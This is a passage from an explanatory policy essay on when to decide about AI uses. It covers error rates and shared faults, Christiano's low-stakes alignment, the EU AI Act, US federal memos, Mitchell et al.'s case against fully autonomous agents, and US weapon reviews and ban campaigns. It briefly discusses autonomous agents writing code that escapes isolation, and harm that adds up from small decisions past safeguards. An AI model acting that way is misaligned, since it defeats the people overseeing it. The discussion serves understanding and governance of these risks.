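But somebody has to do the protective work. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have done little of it, because resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. RAND (2026), a research organisation that also wants resilience to be the central goal of AI policy, concludes that the wait-and-see approach has failed to produce it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. If governments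 will not prepare, releasing systems first means accepting the harm as well as the benefits.

Waiting for evidence also takes time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, favours starting with laws requiring companies to disclose information, so that legislators can write stricter rules once they know more. He is right that laws are hard to undo, so hasty regulation creates a Collingridge problem of its own. But he also expects very powerful AI within a year or two, and Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that governments cannot learn and legislate that fast. Narayanan and Kapoor can be more patient because they expect the effects to take decades. Even so, Kapoor and several co-authors accept in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI should not control critical systems on its own.

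### Errors that release does not reveal

After release, developers learn only about the errors that someone notices. Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, so researchers can count the cases the software missed. An employer who lets software reject job applicants never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. MiDAS is an intermediate case, because the people it wrongly accused knew of the error long before the agency did.

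Small trials often miss rare errors. Suppose a system makes a disastrous mistake once in every 10,000 uses, and its developer first releases it for 1,000 uses. There is about a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong. If that encourages the developer to allow a million uses, the developer can expect about 100 disasters. Even a trial of 10,000 uses would miss the fault more than a third of the time. Learning through use is a good approach when the mistakes are minor, such as a garbled invoice.

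Some errors also can't be repaired after release. A company can correct a model for every customer at once if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and no correction helps someone whom an error has killed. OpenAI accepts part of this. It says the risks of some future models may be too great for ordinary release, and that it might then test them in secure settings, offer them only to trusted users, or release their outputs instead of the models themselves. It would have to make those choices before it had any evidence from public use.

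### Seeing and stopping a use

If a government allows general-purpose models but forbids using them to choose people to kill, someone has to notice violations and be able to stop them.

A developer that hosts its own model can read the requests and close accounts, but it may not be able to tell what a request is for. A traffic planner and an artillery unit might both ask for a count of the lorries in an aerial photograph. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't see how they use it. A developer may see equally little of what an armed force does on its own secure networks, which is one reason Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models matters.

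An order to stop a use can also cut off people it wasn't aimed at. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that within hours the company disabled both models for every customer. Presumably it had no quick way to tell who was foreign. A government that regulates uses needs more precise controls, and developers have to build them into the service before anyone breaks a rule.

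### Setting a purpose at each adaptation

People who want to decide early have a good reply to the problem of general-purpose models. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge notes still has to choose the task, gather examples, decide which omissions are dangerous and test the result. This work counts as building, even though another company trained the model, and the hospital can ask beforehand whether a machine should do the job. HEAT's questions about the problem, existing methods and past failures make sense at that point. Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction between a model and a product supports this reply, since it places the decision with the product.

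The reply does not settle whether a company should train the general-purpose model at all. Some abilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software, come with the model, and an attacker can use them without further work.

It also weakens as adapting a model gets easier. The hospital's project might take months and involve doctors, engineers and lawyers. A manager who pastes 200 job applications into a chatbot and asks for the best ten has given the model a new purpose in one sentence, with no meeting where anyone could object. A hiring law can still apply to that manager, but only as a rule about use.

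Weapons mostly resemble the hospital's project. Engineers have to connect the model to sensors and a warhead, train it on military targets and test the whole system, so an armed force has many chances to decide whether the weapon should exist. Targeting advice can take much less work. An officer with access to a chatbot could paste in a day's intelligence reports and ask which building to strike first, even if nobody had decided beforehand that software should answer that question.

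## Low-stakes and high-stakes uses

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a restaurant may have a bad dinner, but can choose better next time. If a military officer asks the same chatbot which building to strike and acts on a wrong answer, nobody can undo the mistake. Most people would let developers learn by trial and error in the first case, but would want a decision about the second before anyone tries it, even though the software is identical. Most uses fall between these two, so it helps to know what raises the stakes.

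### What raises the stakes

The stakes of a use depend mostly on how grave the harm from a single error could be and whether anyone could undo it. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The size of a harm doesn't determine whether it is permanent. A bank that wrongly takes £5,000 from a customer can return it with interest, while a clinic that deletes the only copy of an old scan can't get it back. Delay can also make a harm permanent, since a refund three years later does not restore a home the customer lost in the meantime.

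The number of people one error affects also matters, because a bad command to a power grid can black out a city, while a bad film recommendation spoils one viewer's evening.

It also matters whether the person harmed can object. A customer who gets a wrong bill complains, so the company corrects the bill and learns that something is broken. Job applicants rarely learn that software turned them down. People killed by a weapon cannot complain, and their relatives may find no office that will hear them.

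The last test is whether one error repeats across every copy of a system. These tests do not add up to a score, and they can give conflicting results. A spam filter reaches hundreds of millions of people, but its mistakes are mostly small and users can reverse them. Grave and permanent harm alone makes a use high-stakes. The other tests show how far the harm could spread and how soon anybody would notice.

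### The same error rate in two jobs

Suppose a program sorts a million photographs into albums and puts 1% of them in the wrong one. That leaves 10,000 corrections. At five seconds each they take about 14 hours, and the owners can ignore most of them. Now suppose that software with the same error rate chooses the targets for 10,000 strikes. The result is 100 wrongful attacks, from a system that made a hundredth as many decisions. (The 1% is invented, and false alarms in real target recognition vary a great deal with the surroundings.)

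The error rate would have to be under one in 10,000 to bring the expected number of wrongful attacks below one. Testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without error to be 95% confident of that. A fair judgment would also compare the 100 wrongful attacks with the number soldiers would have made in the same strikes.

But even if soldiers also erred 1% of the time, their mistakes would do less damage than the software's. Suppose many different crews carried out 100 strikes a day for 100 days. Each crew would err for its own reasons, such as fatigue or a misread map. Together they would make about 100 wrongful attacks, almost certainly between 70 and 130, or roughly one a day.

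Suppose instead that copies of one program make every strike, and that the program has a hidden fault. When wet snow covers the roofs of vehicles, it misclassifies all of them as military lorries. If there is a 1% chance of such weather on any day, and every strike on such a day is wrong, the long-run average is still 100 wrongful attacks per campaign. But a campaign has a 37% chance of having none and a 26% chance of having 200 or more. A hundred wrongful attacks in one day could wreck a town or widen a war before anyone saw the pattern. Campaigns with no wrongful attacks are also a problem, because they encourage commanders to trust the program with more.

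Shared faults also defeat the usual remedy for mistakes, a second opinion. If two people check targets independently and each is wrong 1% of the time, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 targets. Two copies of a program with the same error rate will make the same mistakes, so both will be wrong once in 100. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, recount a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and bomber crews ran to their stations. People found the error by checking other warning systems, which would not have helped if those systems had shared the fault.

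The contrast is less sharp in practice, because soldiers share training and sometimes the same bad intelligence. Engineers who find a shared fault can also remove it from every copy they control at once, although it may already have caused harm.

### Errors that retraining can fix

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, defines low-stakes situations in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

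In a low-stakes use like this, developers do not have to foresee every awkward case. When new packaging confuses the depot's classifier, the company can retrain it at little cost.

Christiano also states the idea mathematically. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, k the number of decisions the system makes before it has learned from its latest mistakes, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total results to fall short of an ideal system's by no more than a fixed multiple of ρk√T. Four times as many decisions only double the permitted shortfall, so the permitted average shortfall per decision keeps falling. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage a system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for a simple class of training problems that excludes neural networks.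 Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not prove it.

The depot easily qualifies as a low-stakes use. If a misrouted parcel costs at most £4 and the company retrains every night on that day's 5,000 parcels, ρk is £20,000, the most a day could cost if every parcel were misrouted.

A long delay in noticing errors can rule out a use of AI even when each error is fairly small. An agency can withdraw a false accusation of fraud and repay the money, but Michigan's agency took more than two years to notice that MiDAS was making false accusations. Software that screens job applicants is worse in this respect, because the employer has no record of wrong rejections to retrain it on.

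Lethal force is a high-stakes use of AI. One decision can kill a single person or everyone in a building, and an armed force may find out late, or never, whom a strike killed. Retraining the system afterward can protect only the people in later strikes.

Whether a use of AI counts as low-stakes depends on whose losses are counted, which Christiano's definition does not settle. The definition measures losses against the total at stake, so in a large enough war, a decision that kills 100 people can count as low-stakes. A general might accept this because a war consists of thousands of decisions and he cares about the average result. But the people who die lose everything in one decision, and a good average across other decisions does not help them. Lawyers applying the law of war also judge each attack on its own facts.

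Christiano proposed the idea as a way to divide up a research problem, leaving catastrophes for separate work, not as a rule about what to build. He also warned that small decisions can add up. Even if safeguards split every big change into tiny pieces spread over thousands of days, AI systems could still do great harm if people did not understand the pieces. People therefore need to monitor the combined effect of decisions as well as individual errors.

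### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four risk groups under the AI Act. High-risk systems are either intended for listed uses or parts of regulated products.

| Group | Examples | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons; some social scoring | No sale or use | Since 2 February 2025 |
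| High-risk: listed uses | Recruitment, credit, border control | Risk management, logs, data checks, human oversight, registration | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products | A safety component in a toy that needs outside assessment | Broadly the same | From 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that AI is involved | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, computer games | None | – |

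An estimate made while the Commission was preparing the Act put 85% of systems in the last group, so the law leaves most uses open to experiment.

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were running late. Systems already in service when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

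Much of the sorting depends on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company therefore has to say what a product is for before selling it, which is close to what advocates of early decisions want. The law can also treat the same software differently depending on where it is used. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini of the Commission's proposed reading of the Act, gives the example of a program that grades students, which is high-risk in a university but not in a language-learning app. Having a person make the final choice does not automatically change the classification, so a tool that only advises a recruiter can still be high-risk.

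Some of the draft's risk classifications are debatable. It treats software that predicts who will become a victim of crime as high-risk, but not software that predicts where crime will happen. Yet if software that predicts locations learns from arrest records, it can keep sending officers back to the same streets, affecting the people who live there.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the duties by describing its product vaguely, because a general-purpose system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes them. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can also take on the provider's duties. The employer of the manager who pasted 200 job applications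 into a chatbot might therefore legally become the provider of a recruitment system, though regulators could enforce the duties only if they learned of the use.

The newest bans, in force since 2 December 2026, depend less on purpose. They cover systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child sexual abuse. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system for making such images, or by selling one where they are a foreseeable and repeatable result without taking reasonable precautions. But providers may still develop the underlying ability, so the decision about what to allow comes at the point of sale, later than advocates of early decisions would like.

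None of this applies to weapons. Recital 24 of the Act excludes systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, on the grounds that international law is a better framework for lethal force and that national security belongs to the member states. The exclusion depends on how a system is used. The Act does not cover an army's military use of the depot's classifier, even if nobody alters the software, but it does cover police use of a system borrowed from an army. A post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, points out that national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart. The exclusion is based on who has the power to regulate, so we can't infer from it how high the stakes are.

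### "High-impact" AI in the US government

American federal policy makes a similar distinction for the government's own software. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, that replaced several risk levels with a single category, "high-impact" AI. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, a system is high-impact if its output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, jobs, health or safety. Agencies had to test such systems before deployment and assess their likely effects.

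Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, and they had to publish any exemptions they granted. Publishing exemptions is a useful check because outsiders can see where an agency decided not to apply the rules. The memorandum is weaker than the EU Act in one respect, since it binds agencies but not companies. Like the Act, it leaves out military uses, because it is addressed to "non-security" agencies.

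### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, instead draw the line by how much control people hand over. They argue that developers should not build fully autonomous AI agents for any use. An AI agent is software that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out. The paper sorts such software into five levels, which the table illustrates with a program that handles customer complaints.

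| Level | What the AI model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Summarises each complaint |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | Sends a complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which prepared function runs, and with what inputs | Issues a refund and sets the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, in what order, and when to stop | Checks the order, emails the courier, then refunds |
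| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program that alters the billing records |

They collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports to compare the levels, and considered how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy. For example, an agent that needs less guidance saves its user more time. But errors early in a chain of steps spread to later ones, and an agent with wider access can leak or destroy more.

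At every level of autonomy below the highest, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting strangers. At the highest level, the agent writes its own code and may do things that no developer thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in moving to that level and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend systems that leave people some control.

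Mitchell and colleagues respond to two opposing views. Some researchers think that building fully autonomous machines would help explain human intelligence, or that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Others think artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most things people can, would help with problems such as hunger and climate change but would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a machine like that.

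Other objections concern the scale itself. The paper's introduction describes full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the scale requires only that the model create and run new code, which ordinary programming assistants now routinely do. An assistant that writes and runs a script to tidy a spreadsheet on an isolated computer is at the top of the scale, yet it can do almost no harm. That depends on the isolation holding, and Mitchell and colleagues fear that unforeseen code will get around such barriers. They also argue carefully from sources, many of them promotional, but do not count accidents at each level.

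On this scale, a missile that fires whenever its classifier reports a tank is only a router, because the model picks between two paths that engineers prepared. It may still be a fully autonomous weapon in the military sense, with nobody able to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues treat loss of life as the gravest risk and name autonomous weapons as a concern, but their levels measure a program's freedom, and a very simple program can kill. A rule about lethal force therefore has to refer to the program's use as well as its level of autonomy.

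### When a tool changes jobs

The stakes of an AI system change when its use changes. An army might buy software to plan fuel deliveries. The program predicts which units will run short and ranks roads and depots by how much delay their loss would cause. If it makes a mistake, a tanker arrives late and planners fix the problem the next day.

Then an intelligence officer feeds the program reports about the enemy's lorries, and the same ranking shows which enemy depot matters most. Staff first read the list as background, but some months later they attach it to requests for strikes. Eventually the officers who choose targets begin each morning with its top ten entries. An error in the ranking can now kill people, though nobody has retrained the program or held a meeting where someone could have objected to the new use.

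This is a strong argument against labeling a product once and never reviewing the label. It is a weaker argument against deciding early about weapons themselves. A drone with a warhead is high-stakes from the first drawing because it is designed to destroy things, so a government can decide about it then. Planning software can have both low-stakes and high-stakes uses, so approving it for deliveries settles very little about whether it should be used to select targets.

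An early decision about software needs to include the conditions that would reopen it. The EU's rule about changes of purpose does this for civilian systems, and an army could do something similar by requiring fresh approval before the program's output goes into a strike request. But each change of use looks like a small extension, and the people who would have to report it are the ones who find it useful. A condition that an outsider can check, such as a new source of data or a new office receiving the list, will therefore work better than asking staff whether the purpose has changed. Company limits, including OpenAI's contractual ban on high-stakes automated decisions, have the same problem because someone has to notice when a decision has become high-stakes.

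## Weapon reviews: where a decision before building is already required

Most states have accepted a legal duty to examine a new weapon while it is still under study, and the United States also requires a separate policy review for many autonomous weapons. An army that wants a new missile needs permission, at least formally, but one that starts using its fuel-planning software to rank targets may never have to ask for it.

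### Article 36

The legal duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when a state studies a weapon, so the first check comes roughly when advocates of early decisions want it, before engineers have built anything. Because the duty also covers acquisition, a state cannot avoid it by buying a weapon from abroad.

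Reviewers usually start by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then ask whether it would cause suffering that serves no military purpose, whether its users could direct it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. They consider the weapon's normal, expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. They can also attach conditions to an approval. For example, a reviewer might approve a tank-hunting drone for open desert but forbid it in towns, where its classifier would have to tell tanks from far more civilian vehicles.

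More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, Russia and China, but the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not. The ICRC believes every state must review its weapons anyway, because a state cannot obey the law of war without knowing whether its weapons can comply. The United States has conducted legal reviews since 1974 but treats them as a matter of policy, as Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules*.

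Few states seem to review weapons regularly. Lawyers have usually counted about 20 or fewer states with a standing review procedure. The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them, so the true number may be higher, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was thorough or whether any review has stopped a weapon.

### The American review, step by step

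The US directive on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, adds a senior review to the ordinary legal one. Suppose the army wants a drone that circles over a valley for an hour and dives on anything its classifier recognises as a tank. No operator chooses a particular tank, and the directive does not count a class of targets, such as one model of tank, as a "specific target group". The drone therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials must approve it twice.

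| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
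| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions; operators can understand it and switch it off; engineers can reprogram it quickly; monitoring and a full legal review are in place |

The American rule requires the first review before the expensive stage of building, but not before all building. The Department of Defense defines formal development of a major weapon as beginning at Milestone B. For other weapons, it begins after the preliminary design review, which closes the phase in which engineers mature the technology. By then the army may already have a working prototype of the drone. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

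Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking objects in sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles by attacking objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

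The Phalanx gun falls in the second group because it shoots at missiles while a sailor watches. A gun that guarded the same ship by choosing and shooting at people would need approval. The third exemption, added in 2023, extends the self-defence argument to machines with nobody aboard. The case for firing without approval is weaker there, because a delay would endanger equipment, not a crew.

The military service that wants a weapon plays a large part in deciding whether it needs review. Acquisition guidance should require the service to document why an exemption applies, but a service or agency must ask before the working group that supports the senior reviewers will advise on that question.

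The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version drops that restriction from its waiver clause, although another part still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of waivers and to report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

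The public knows little about how the review has been used. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Human Rights Watch. Officials declined to discuss particular weapons when DefenseScoop (2023) asked, and DefenseScoop (2026) found the department still largely silent. The absence of known reviews could mean that the services evaded the process, or that the process worked by leading designers to keep a person in charge of choosing targets so they could avoid a troublesome review. With no published refusals, it is hard to judge how readily the reviewers would reject a weapon.

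### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to revise the directive. As of early December, no revised version had appeared in public reports, so the 2023 text is the latest known. If the Pentagon has finished the update, the public doesn't know what it changed. Almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still listed revising the review requirements among the remedies under debate. The defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees may know more.

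The memorandum does show the direction, calling for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while also requiring rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how a quick revision would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths, including those caused by bad recommendations from decision-support software (Gallego, 2026). He also raised a less discussed risk, that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally expels American forces.

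Horowitz is less worried. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he told NOTUS that his team wrote the 2023 version to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is reasonable for weapons that might hit their own side, but less reassuring for errors that harm foreign civilians, which commanders feel less directly. Congress may also intervene. The House committee's defence bill would also require the Pentagon to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and the Senate's version would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

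### Weapons that change after approval

A review examines a weapon at one moment, which works for an artillery shell because it behaves much the same ten years later. But an AI model benefits from retraining on new battlefield data, and Wood and Hamilton point out that a small change in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different. Smaller changes need only retesting. But the directive does not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial. A retrained classifier might have the same structure, purpose and average accuracy as the old one but confuse ambulances with lorries when the old one did not.

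Testing may also be too slow. At 1,000 realistic trials a day, which would be very fast for anything that has to fly, testers would need a month to run the 30,000 it takes to show an error rate below one in 10,000. A developer who retrained the model every two weeks would have produced two newer versions by then. Reviewers could instead approve the retraining process and a set of limits on where and when the weapon may be used and what types of target it may attack, then spot-check each version. Those limits would hold even when the classifier changed, so civilians' safety would depend more on them.

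Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies, where they could flag problems during design. That should prevent some expensive rework, since a defect that reviewers find only at the end can force engineers to redo every version built on it. However, the companies would decide when to consult the advisers and whether to follow their advice. An adviser who has spent a year helping to design a weapon is also a poor choice to judge it, so someone else would still have to do the formal review.

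### Models bought ready-made

The June memorandum directs American agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. When an armed force does this, a company has already made many of the choices that an early review would examine, including what data to collect and which mistakes to correct in training. A state that has joined the Protocol must still review the resulting weapon under Article 36 when it acquires or adopts it, but its reviewers may have to judge a model whose training they cannot inspect. The American directive requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and strict enforcement of this requirement could rule out some commercial models.

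The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule was probably written with disputes over company limits in mind, but it could also help reviewers, because a supplier could not quietly replace the model they had tested with a newer one.

Monitoring after purchase looks patchy. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI. The survey does not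 show that anyone broke the directive, because the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the office that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Software that may not count as a weapon

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems". If target-finding software is part of a missile launcher, the launcher is a semi-autonomous weapon and needs testing but not senior review. The same software on a staff officer's laptop may fall outside the directive.

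The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system is unclear on whether it covers software that only advises. One sentence would include any military AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The formal definition includes only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a program that sends an officer a list of targets might still not require review. Article 36 offers a better basis for including such programs because it covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, and software that determines which buildings an air force considers first is plausibly part of its method. States differ on whether to read Article 36 that way.

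Reviewing only the munition can miss the cause of a disaster. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. A missile that worked perfectly would still have hit the school. It has not been publicly established that AI chose the target, but software that ranks targets would use the same kind of records.

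For now, the Pentagon governs much of this through its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 but did not publish. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

### Ten days for a legal review

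On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons that stop drones. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. The military services must share completed reviews, and they may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant interim approval when tests show a low or manageable risk.

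Much of this is sensible. Drones threaten bases now, and many countermeasures are jammers or guns aimed at machines, which raise fewer legal questions than weapons aimed at people. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Ten days may be plenty to review a jammer that four other units have already bought. The ten days also start only when the lawyers have what they need, so a careful reviewer can ask for more test results first.

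The incentives are more worrying than the 30-day deadline. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November, that also requires senior officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The announcement mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. A lawyer with doubts about how an AI-guided interceptor behaves near a town can therefore easily avoid trouble by approving it.

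Reusing old approvals is also riskier for AI than for jammers. A classifier that tells drones from birds over a desert base may do worse beside a coastal city full of gulls and hobby aircraft. Under the memorandum, lawyers and engineers can treat the new location as a material change, but somebody has to notice the difference and be willing to slow things down.

### What reviewers are not asked

A weapon review can establish that a weapon is unlawful, or too unreliable for the conditions in which commanders want to use it. Under the American directive's flow chart, a weapon that fails must not be developed or fielded. But the directive bans no type of weapon in advance. It also defines the acceptable level of failure in relation to the mission, and states that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

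Suppose engineers built a checkpoint gun that identified enemy fighters as accurately as the best soldiers, obeyed every limit and stopped when told to. A legal reviewer would have little reason to reject it, but someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill a person would object as strongly as ever. The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes closest to addressing that objection, but "appropriate" is left undefined, and officials can satisfy the requirement by judging carefully when and where to switch the gun on.

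Blinding lasers show the difference between reviewing a weapon under existing law and changing that law. In 1988 American army lawyers concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers would be lawful under existing law. In 1995 states made a political decision to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely.

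## The case for banning fully autonomous weapons

Campaigners want states to ban some autonomous weapons before armies come to rely on them, as states did with blinding lasers. They argue that these weapons will hit the wrong people. Many also think no machine should decide whether a person dies, an objection that would apply even to a checkpoint gun that never made a mistake.

### What campaigners want

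The ICRC proposes a treaty with two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people directly, along with any whose behaviour their users cannot understand, predict and explain. They would restrict the rest through the ICRC's limits on time, area, supervision, the presence of civilians and the number of attacks. Forces could aim those weapons only at things that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and a weapon that nobody could supervise would have to destroy or disable itself. For some familiar weapons, the proposal would probably work out like this:

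| Weapon | What it attacks | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a warship | Missiles | Allowed, with a sailor able to stop it |
| Harpy loitering munition | Military radars | Allowed away from civilians, for a limited time and area, if it can disable itself |
| Drone with a trained tank classifier | Tanks | Prohibited if its users cannot predict and explain what it does; otherwise restricted |
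| Checkpoint gun with a supervisor | People | Prohibited, however accurate |
| Anti-personnel mine | People | Prohibited, as a 1997 treaty already requires of its members |

It is unclear whether the ban would cover the tank-hunting drone. The ICRC names machine learning as a feature likely to make a weapon's effects unpredictable, and almost every modern image classifier depends on it. A strict reading would therefore ban most AI-guided weapons that find their own targets, including those that attack only vehicles. A looser reading would allow any classifier that had passed enough tests in conditions like those of the attack.

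The proposal would ban a supervised gun that shoots at people but could allow an unsupervised munition that attacks radars, so "fully autonomous weapons" only roughly describes what campaigners want to prohibit. The ICRC cites the law on mines as a precedent for treating weapons that target people differently from those that target objects. States first tried restrictions, in 1980 and 1996, such as fencing minefields and limiting how long a mine stayed live. Most decided this was not enough, and in 1997 they banned mines set off by a person but left anti-vehicle mines legal.

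Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights*, written with a Harvard Law School clinic, proposes a similar treaty that would also apply to police forces. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and weapons without meaningful human control, which requires that a person have enough understanding, time and power to govern an attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* gives examples of weapons that lack such control, such as those whose users cannot limit where or how long they operate and those that can change their own mission without human approval. The coalition would ban weapons that target people, even those under human control. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked states to negotiate a protocol that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

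### What "ban" means

The early demands were broader than the ICRC's current position. Human Rights Watch (2012) wanted a treaty that would "absolutely prohibit" developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons, and Amnesty International (2016) called a total ban "the only real solution". The ICRC now says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

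The change is smaller than it sounds, because people who wanted a total ban often defined the weapons narrowly. In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, wanted an outright ban but did not count missile defence as an autonomous weapon, since the target is not a human being. Existing defensive systems mostly fall outside the bans that campaigners propose, either because the definition excludes them or because they belong to the second tier.

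António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in 2018 that international law should ban machines with the power to take human lives. In October 2023, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, made their first joint appeal, asking states to agree on binding prohibitions and restrictions by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. In August 2026, they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" and again asked for prohibitions and restrictions. Associated Press noted in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) that this is less than a blanket ban.

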